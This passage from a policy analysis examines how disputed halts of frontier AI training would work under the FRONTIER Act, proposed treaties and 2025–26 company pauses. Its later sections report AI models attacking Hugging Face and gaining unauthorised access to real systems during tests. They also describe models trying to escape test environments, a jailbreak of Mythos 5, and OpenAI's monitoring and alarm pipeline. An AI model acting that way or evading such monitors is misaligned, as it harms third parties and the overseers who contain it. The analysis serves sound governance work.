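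By contrast, a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act expires unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0 and the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed. The Secretary must rule by day 40, and the provisional order ends seven days after the ruling or on day 45, whichever comes first. A final order issued before then lasts 90 days, so the restrictions could run until about day 135. The Secretary can then renew them for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

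If the Secretary hasn't ruled on the hearing by day 45, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary then can't issue a final order, because the bill allows one only while a provisional order is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. One missed deadline could therefore let the developer restart a dangerous run.

This arrangement generally puts pressure on the right person, the official who controls the timetable. But the developer controls much of the evidence, and nothing in the bill's emergency section pauses the deadline if the developer is slow to hand it over. A developer that expected to lose could try to delay until the official ran out of time. It would suit this bill well to add the remedy discussed earlier, which lets the decision-maker draw conclusions against whoever withheld the records.

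Under the bill, an order can stop all development or only part of it, and can depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs or weights. It would not automatically cover a model that the developer had trained separately, even with methods learned from the restricted run.

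Training continues by default until the Secretary acts. A government-licensed auditor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours, but the referral does not pause training. The bill provides hearings only for developers, so a watchdog that thought the Secretary had wrongly declined to act would have no equivalent procedure.

The trigger would probably cause its own disputes. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The risk is *imminent* if it is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the catastrophe can be far off. A developer would no doubt argue that "imminent" means the catastrophe is close, and that a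 checkpoint locked in secure storage threatens nobody.

Fines might not be enough to enforce such an order. In the earlier example, where a disputed run used a fifth of a budget like Anthropic's, idle chips cost about $22 million a day, more than the maximum daily fine for a single violation under either bill. The FRONTIER Act also allows prison sentences of up to ten years for wilful violations, which executives are likely to take more seriously than fines.

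### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed a narrower power that does not include stopping training. The government could fine a developer for deploying an inadequately protected model, forbid it to deploy more models until it corrected the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

Anthropic offered several limits on the agency's power that legislators could combine. One would let the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent evaluator's finding that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not rely on its own opinion of the risk. Another would make the agency sue for any remedy. If a catastrophic risk was imminent, the agency might be allowed to impose a provisional remedy first, but that remedy would end after a set period unless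 a court upheld it.

Anthropic did not specify the period. Its length matters a great deal because, under this expiry rule, the restriction ends if the judge does not rule in time. The rule gives the judge less reason to rule quickly than the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary, because the Secretary wants to keep the order in force and a judge should have no preference. A developer with a weak case would benefit from making complicated arguments that take a long time to hear.

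In October, Politico obtained Anthropic's draft of an AI safety bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reported that the draft would also have made the Commerce Department in effect the only agency able to stop a model. Safety advocates objected that this would make dangerous models harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

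By November, Amodei had gone further than the company's June framework, though he still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises five principles that Amodei wants in law. Under these, government testers or licensed outsiders could block internal training as well as releases. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models unless safety and security improved to match. The thresholds would put the burden of proof on the developer, so an unresolved dispute could stop a training run.

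Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. This partial freeze would start and end without a ruling on whether the model had crossed a threshold. A developer would therefore gain nothing by disputing a test result, though it could still dispute whether its model was "significantly" more capable. The weakness is that the freeze would end on schedule even if testers had found something alarming, so the law would need a way to extend it.

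Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this hopelessly inadequate. At the 120-day doubling time used earlier, the best models' time horizons grow by about 8% in 14 days, compared with 41% in 60 days. Two weeks is also barely enough time for METR to measure a new model, so the voluntary version could easily end before anyone knew whether to extend it.

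Congress would also have to decide how much to leave to the states. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. The FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from adding their own substantive duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. For example, a state could not create an interim halt by requiring developers to obtain an auditor's certificate before continuing to train.

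### Whether an order should bind at once

Both bills keep an order in force while the developer challenges it. The main argument for this is that a developer with a hopeless case, like D in the bargaining example, could otherwise keep training for weeks by having a lawyer send a letter. If an order took effect only after a hearing, the developer would also have time to copy the weights or use the model to prepare its successor, and no later ruling could reverse that.

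There are also serious objections to immediate orders. An official who acts within days will have little evidence and will sometimes be wrong. A mistaken 45-day order against the run in the earlier example would waste about $1 billion if the chips sat idle. An official might also use the power to punish a company for unrelated reasons or to help its competitors. Because of this danger, Anthropic proposed treating developers consistently and giving them expedited court review. A developer that fears an immediate order may also avoid tests that could reveal a dangerous ability, at least if it chooses its own tests.

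The FRONTIER Act addresses some of these objections. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too imminent. At the hearing, the developer can see the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, and courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose 45 days to an order that no independent judge had examined.

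An order that takes effect immediately is therefore easiest to defend if it begins as a partial freeze and a judge can review it within about a week. At that stage, as in Bray's approach to injunctions, the judge would only need to ask whether the government had raised a serious question and whether a narrower order would contain the danger. Whether the model was actually dangerous could be decided later. Such a review would catch the worst abuses without letting a developer suspend the order just by filing a challenge.

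## Proposed treaties and joint projects: who would stop, and for how long

An order under either of the two bills would stop one American company while its competitors kept training. Under several broader proposals, a problem found in one laboratory would also stop training at other laboratories or in whole countries. Most of these proposals describe what has to stop in much more detail than what happens when somebody disputes the reason for stopping.

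### When one finding stops everyone

Coordinated pausing, an early proposal by Alaga and Schuett (2023), has five steps. A model is tested, and if it fails, its developer pauses. Other developers working on similar models then pause too. After an investigation, they resume once the models meet a safety threshold.

The third step would remove a rival's gain from delay, as a freeze on state B's national laboratory would in the bargaining example. But it would expose every developer to every other developer's disputes. Suppose five developers each have one disputed finding a year, the disputes don't overlap, and each takes 90 days. The pauses would total 450 days a year, so training would never restart. With a 25-day limit on each pause, the total would be 125 days, or about a third of the year. Alaga and Schuett want the trigger to be rare for this reason, though they leave others to set the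 level. A narrow definition of "similar" models would also reduce the time developers spend paused.

They describe four versions, from the easiest to introduce to the most binding:

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
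| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's recommendation |

Only the contract version has a dispute procedure, in which an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, resolves conflicts. Alaga and Schuett give the arbitrator no deadline and don't discuss whether an objection suspends the pause. A failed test triggers the pause and only meeting a safety threshold ends it, which suggests that everyone stays paused, with no time limit, while the arbitrator decides.

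Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor comes close to the best mix of desirable and feasible, and that a legal requirement should eventually follow. But the same auditor runs the tests, announces the failure and decides when work may resume, so a developer that thinks the test was contaminated would have to persuade the body that ran it. Adding the arbitrator from the contract version would cost little.

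A weakness of the contract is that a developer can pay the penalty instead of pausing. Agreements between competitors to stop work may also break American and European competition law. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could reduce this risk by making separate commitments to a third party, which would then pass on news of a failed test.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This covers only capabilities that have been detected, so the result doesn't show how many of the experts would support a pause while the detection is still in dispute.

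### Permission before training

Coordinated pausing lets developers train until a model fails a test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the decision to allow a training run is made before it starts. Its four drafters, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) for decades if necessary. They would prefer to limit models by capability, but argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. The treaty therefore bases its limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

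The proposed treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and post-training runs above 10<sup>23</sup>. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> need permission. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so the joint laboratory's frontier run would be illegal and the four states would have no reason to argue about the model's hacking skills. They would argue instead about smaller runs, or about whether a state was hiding a large one.

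Under the draft, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, makes policy by consensus. A technical body handles the daily work, but either government can veto its decisions. Whether a disputed activity may continue depends on what kind of activity it is:

| Matter in dispute | What happens in the meantime | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed run that needs permission | It doesn't start | Written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors |
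| A run above the limits that a government discovers | It stops | Approval from the technical body |
| An approved run that shows worrying abilities | The technical body can order a pause | The technical body's judgment that the run is safe |
| Chips whose use inspectors can't verify well enough | They stay switched off | Better verification |
| An emergency change to the limits | It applies at once | It lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it |
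| Any other suspected violation | No general rule | A decision by the Council, with no deadline |

The rule for chips is a "cannot rule out" rule like those discussed earlier, since doubt alone is enough to keep them switched off.

Under the draft, one government's objection can stop a run from starting, because either inspector can withhold approval. Once the run is under way, either government can, on a literal reading, veto an order to pause it, even if its own company is doing the training. If the four states copied these rules, B could block a harmless run without any evidence, and D could keep a dangerous one going after the panel had reported. They would do better to exclude D from any vote on whether the run stays paused, or to leave that decision to the arbiters.

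The emergency rule has a similar problem. If the head of the technical body tightens a limit because waiting would be dangerous, a government that dislikes the change can restore the old limit just by withholding its consent for 30 days, regardless of the evidence.

A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to help resolve it or to order an inspection of the suspected site. The host must allow access within 24 hours. But the Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites.

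Scher and colleagues chose these short time limits hoping that states would wait for a ruling before taking what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. But the limits cover only the accused state's reply and inspectors' access, not the ruling. A state with credible evidence of a serious violation may act alone, as a last resort or in an emergency, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. So if the Council can't agree, the dispute could last until one side stops waiting. A deadline for the ruling, with a named arbiter to take over if the Council misses it, would make the treaty considerably safer.

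### Setting limits by the time left to respond

In arms control, *breakout time* is how long a state would need to build a forbidden weapon after deciding to break the rules. For AI, Scher and colleagues define it as the time between a group starting to create a superintelligence and succeeding. A limit based on breakout time depends on how quickly other states could respond, as well as on what a model can do today.

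The draft, for example, would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The same chips would need nearly two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, which would give inspectors plenty of time to notice.

That margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. If the treaty failed to slow this trend, after one year the 16 chips would need about eight months to reach the same capability. After two years they would need about 11 weeks, so someone could finish the run before the arbiters ruled in a 90-day dispute. The parties would have to lower the limit or shorten the disputes.

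Large monitored sites are a harder case because their owners could break out of an agreement much faster. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They note that if states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

### Plan A and the missing decision procedure

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this strategy, which it calls Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan prohibits very rapid progress driven by automated AI research and requires frontier training centres to publish their architectures and training methods.

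Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a plan to eventually equip data-centre chips with cryptographic software that would let either China or the United States halt them at any time. Training would therefore continue only while both governments allowed it.

This power to halt is very strong, but the plan has little procedure for using it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published online, quotes a passage in which a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. Nothing in the passage stops the research while they argue, so it seems to continue by default.

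The critique objects that governments sign agreements to replace this kind of bargaining with something more predictable. It also compares the plan with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. A government deciding whether to shut down its rival's chips, by contrast, would have to rely on experts who are known for disagreeing. A threshold finding depends on the same kind of expert judgment, so a disputed one would be a poor reason to shut down a rival's chips when the rival could do the same in return.

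One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought that even muddling through case by case would improve on the present situation, because of the transparency and the threat of mutual shutdown. That may be right, but the country that loses less from idle chips could demand more, as in Rubinstein's bargaining model. The critique raises the same worry about China if its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does.

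Transparency would help arbiters, because the laboratory could not withhold evidence about its training methods, but once public, those methods could not be taken back. In the scenario, companies all over the world quickly notice the Chinese result, so a later ban has to stop all of them. A laboratory in a disputed run could keep most of the benefit of transparency by giving the arbiters full access at once and publishing only after the ruling.

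Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a further danger of long pauses. Computing power piles up while an agreement limits its use in AI development, and if the agreement then collapsed, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. Someone who already expects a catastrophe loses little by taking this risk, but for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, a pause might make things much worse. A 90-day halt would leave far less unused capacity than a ten-year one, though halts from repeated disputes could add up.

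### Slowing down without waiting for a finding

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) sets out four measures that the American government could impose on its own companies:

- a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research
- a ban on using new models for AI research until perhaps nine months after their training ends
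- a limit on the risk that each company may create, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month

The second measure is a partial freeze with a new way of policing safety work. Earlier examples showed that a freeze loses its value if a laboratory can pass off ordinary training as safety research. Under this measure, companies would have to publish the results of work done with the share reserved for safety, and most of the code. A company that used that share to improve its models would also be helping its competitors, so auditors would not have to distinguish safety research from ordinary training.

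This is clever, but it has two drawbacks. Publication would also help developers in other countries. A company might also keep its best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a share of about 5%, small enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capability research.

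Under the fourth measure, several outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the regulator would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the limit. Nobody would have to rule on who was right. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, which is over the limit, even though two of the three put the risk well below it. If the regulator used the median instead, the figure would be 0.5% and work would continue. Companies and governments would fight over the choice of assessors and their weights, but they could do so in advance.

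The first three measures do not depend on a finding about a particular model, at least once they are in force. The group argues for introducing them early, partly because by the time people agree that AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the group's estimates for some narrower measures. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A six-week delay to pretraining alone would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. These estimates come from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they fit the earlier evidence against freezing pretraining alone.

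### How long an agreement lasts

An agreement can also expire while its members still disagree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a limit on training computation that binds NATO members and China. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

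The limit ends unless the members agree to extend it. A state that wants to train larger models therefore gains from rejecting every proposed condition. Finke recognises a related problem with fixed terms, that developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing to expand. The members could instead let the limit rise in steps if they fail to agree, so that neither side gets everything it wants from a deadlock.

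Finke examined eight existing agreements, including nuclear, biological and environmental ones, and found that none set out specific criteria for ending the agreement entirely. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose.

Withdrawal rules also affect disputes. Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond before an outsider caught up. But if the joint laboratory had the same rule, D could give notice on the day of the finding and, if the ruling took 90 days, be free about a month after it. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, and the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. The four states could choose an intermediate rule, such as one under which notice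 given during a dispute takes effect only after the ruling and the disputed weights stay with the laboratory.

### Joint projects

Both treaty proposals mention a single global AI project. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored and cautious project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban. Finke sees the appeal, since developers who no longer competed could spend more on safety, but adds that the project would still have to decide when to impose and lift further restrictions on its own work. Neither paper drafts a charter for making those decisions. Pooling the laboratories reduces rivalry, but the members can still disagree about a test result, as the four states do.

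A national project could reduce rivalry by controlling chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the American president might use the Defense Production Act to direct scarce computing resources to the project, which could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere in the country. It adds that experts dispute whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. If it worked, a halt at the project would no longer let another American company take the lead. But no comparable domestic laboratory would be left to continue useful work, so a halt based on a false finding would do more harm.

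### Rivals outside the agreement

The main objection to all these plans is that if only members have to stop, outsiders can take the lead. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, opposes a pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be allowed to "build AI first".

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the worry about China was overblown. They expected pauses to be too short for Chinese companies to catch up, and American export controls on chips to slow them down. They also thought fear of the Communist Party made these companies less keen to build frontier language models. That last argument looks weak now, given how close Kimi K3.1 Pro has come to the best closed models. The argument that pauses would be too short now depends heavily on how long the pause lasts.

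The AI Futures Project's estimates imply that a halt would shrink the American lead over China by less than the length of the halt. It puts the lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American methods, and that both sources would dry up during a halt. If China closed the gap at a steady rate over that year, a 90-day halt would shrink the lead by 30 to 60 days.

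This reply works only if nearly all the leading American developers stop. If one laboratory halts alone, foreign developers can keep learning from the others, and the halted laboratory loses the full 90 days. The objection about outsiders is therefore an argument for wider halts as well as against halting. The estimate is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause.

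The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to keep out state hackers, so faster progress may simply give China better models to steal. A laboratory that used a halt to improve its security might end up with a longer lead. This favours a partial freeze in which security work continues, at least if the laboratory does that work.

If outsiders kept training, Scher and colleagues would start with export controls and sanctions, and allow force as a last resort. Using force to protect a 90-day halt at one laboratory would be far out of proportion. Lifland's proposal is easier to adapt to a halt of that size. The United States would pause AI research now and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

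The four states could write a similar condition into their interim rule. For example, the halt could become a partial freeze if an independent evaluator found that an outside model had come within 30 days of the joint laboratory's. This would limit how much of their lead they could lose, but it would also loosen the restrictions without new evidence that their own model was safe. They should therefore keep the ban on release and the stricter security, and let only isolated training resume.

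## AI developers' pauses and suspensions in 2025 and 2026

None of these treaties is in force, so the practical examples come from individual companies. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly restricted, paused or postponed work on their own models, and the US government once forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 most closely resembles the joint laboratory's case, because it began with a threshold finding and ended with a ruling.

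### Astra as a partial freeze

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better encryption of the weights. Work that met them could continue with automatic monitoring. Nobody outside the company ordered the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

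On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some training and testing of Astra already met the new standard but "a significant number of workloads" did not. Engineers were moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. The company's largest planned RL run was on hold while staff ran smaller training runs and tests to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

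OpenAI had planned the large run for future versions of Astra, so the freeze covered the model's successors too. A rule limited to the disputed checkpoint would not have covered them.

In the 25 days between the announcement and the designation, OpenAI built an uncontaminated test and had experts try Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model broke into both. This result bears directly on the threshold's wording, and D's argument that the targets weren't really "hardened" would have been hard to maintain afterward, at least if D trusted the testers.

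OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it confirmed the finding that Astra was Critical. The same announcement declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so the designation stopped neither training nor release. Under OpenAI's framework, a developer can resume once its safeguards are adequate, whatever the model can do, so the length of the pause depended on how fast engineers could build them. There is no sign that OpenAI timed the designation to suit itself. Still, a company that decides both whether a model is Critical and whether its safeguards are adequate can delay confirming a finding until doing so would cause little disruption. Outside arbiters would have no reason to wait.

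### The earlier pause in reinforcement learning

OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning before it had doubts about Astra. In July it discovered that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and it shut down the activity on the 20th. Its restrictions over the following weeks overlapped and are easy to confuse.

| What OpenAI restricted | Reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters, where a run could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | From late July; resumed one workload at a time |
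| RL on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks from late July |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security standard | Astra might be Critical | From 7 August; resumed one workload at a time |
| The largest planned RL run | Both | On hold by 18 August; restarted on 28 August |

Astra had no part in the attack. The two-week RL pause was a response to poor containment and would have made sense even if every model had been well below the threshold. Press reports conflated the two issues. On 18 August, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, when the company was still saying only that it might. That difference determines whether training stops under a rule that restricts only models that have reached a threshold.

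OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits on Astra would also prevent defenders from doing some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

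Some critics thought the pauses came too late. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come "before there's any absurd loss of control events". This is a fair criticism of the RL pause, which followed an attack on another company, but less fair to the Astra freeze, which OpenAI announced within a day of its finding. However, some outside experts thought the models in the July attack had reached Critical. If they were right, OpenAI should have made a finding about those models more than two weeks earlier.

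Others thought the pauses covered too little. Gizmodo accused OpenAI and Anthropic of paying lip service to global guardrails while continuing internal development. This objection is weak by itself, because a partial freeze is supposed to let some development continue. Outsiders also couldn't check what had stopped, which is a harder problem. OpenAI wrote the security standard, decided which workloads met it and described the rest as "a significant number". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Nolan that developers needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

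### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

One part of OpenAI's response is much less ad hoc: its rule for security alarms, mentioned earlier as a model for drafters. An alarm goes through three steps before it reaches staff:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text.
2. If something looks wrong, more powerful automated investigators examine what the model did, any reasoning they can see and the whole sequence of events.
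3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up the activity.
For the most serious alarms, staff then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that nothing is wrong. Otherwise the expiry rule applies, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If each step takes as long as it may, a dangerous run could go on for about an hour after the system first picks it up.

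Such a strict standard is reasonable because after a mistaken pause, the engineers lose only some hours of one workload and resume from a checkpoint. If letting a real breach continue is 99 times as bad as stopping harmless work, then by Posner's formula staff should pause whenever the chance of a real breach is above 1%, which is roughly what "conclusively" means. Stopping a whole frontier run for months does far more harm, so a rule for threshold disputes probably shouldn't require the same certainty.

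It is a little unclear how binding the rule is. Nolan describes the pause as automatic and SecurityWeek writes that staff are required to pause, but OpenAI says only that they are "expected to". Some of the people who have to decide also work on the research that a pause would interrupt.

Anthropic has found that such judgments can go wrong. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on its RL environments, the tasks and scoring systems in which a model trains. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Those reviewers had no 30-minute deadline, and time pressure might make the problem worse. OpenAI could reduce the risk by requiring the safety team to agree before anyone dismisses an alarm.

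When Anthropic's system for security tests detects a model aggressively probing its test environment or trying to escape, the system blocks the action and ends the task, then alerts a person. This is an interim halt of a single task. It works well when the laboratory runs a test thousands of times and can easily spare one attempt.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government stopped access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 while the company disputed the reason. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After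 Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The order did not cover Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A partial freeze could easily have the same effect. If the joint laboratory can't technically separate safety work from its other work, an order to stop only the other work will stop everything. OpenAI spent weeks on that kind of separation, moving one workload after another to secure environments, and the four states should do it before any dispute begins.

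The government cited national security but, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities and somebody had got past them, foreign attackers might be able to do permanent damage within days. An official who believed this would want to stop access before investigating.

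Anthropic accepted that the technique existed but disputed its importance. Anthropic said the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear possible for any developer, so applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. A "cannot rule out" rule has the same problem when it doesn't define what would rule an ability out.

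Accounts differ on the origin of the finding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, while The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* points to a jailbreak posted publicly on 10 June. An interim rule should at least require whoever makes a finding to put the evidence in writing, so that the other side knows what it has to answer.

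Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new detector that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The detector also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so some disruption to users continued after the dispute ended.

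On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic says that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers partly supported Anthropic's side, but nobody ruled on whether the finding had justified the order.

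The settlement looks much like what bargaining theory predicts when having no deal would badly hurt one side. Anthropic was losing business every day, while the government was losing comparatively little. Anthropic's commitments went well beyond the disputed technique and included earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, dedicated teams for joint research, and significant computing power for government tests. It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic agreed to because of the order, since it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and says the commitments partly reflect that work. It had also publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, though through a transparent process set out in law.

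The dispute also led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to begin drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria: how much ability the technique adds to what existing tools already provide, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique in the Amazon report would have scored very low on added ability. Such a scale could have shortened the dispute considerably if both sides had accepted it beforehand.

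As Anthropic describes it, the order restricted access and did not mention training. The ban on access for foreign employees may have slowed some internal work, but the company could keep developing its next model. That was appropriate if the danger was foreign misuse of a released model, but not if officials were worried about what the model might become with more training. The case is therefore better evidence about orders that take effect immediately than about training halts.

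*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Doubts that stopped nothing

A developer can also respond to an uncertain finding by adding safeguards without stopping work. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against theft of the weights and misuse of the model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections. But the model had more knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than its predecessors, and Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that it had crossed the relevant threshold. The company called the step precautionary and provisional. Nobody had much reason to contest it, since customers could still use the model for nearly everything they wanted.

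OpenAI was less cautious in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had already released the model when the Midas Project, a watchdog, objected, and the objection did not lead to any suspension. The default was to continue while the dispute was unresolved. Only California's attorney general can enforce the state's AI law, so the Midas Project could complain but couldn't bring its own case or force a ruling.

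### Other pauses in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (RL) training. In July it had reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and in August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones and suspended its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained suspended pending human review and others pending a better detector.

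Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously argued it had no immediate need to pause as long as its guardrails were followed. These pauses were a response to failures of containment and monitoring, so we can't infer from them what the company would do if a model passed a capability threshold and nothing had gone wrong yet.

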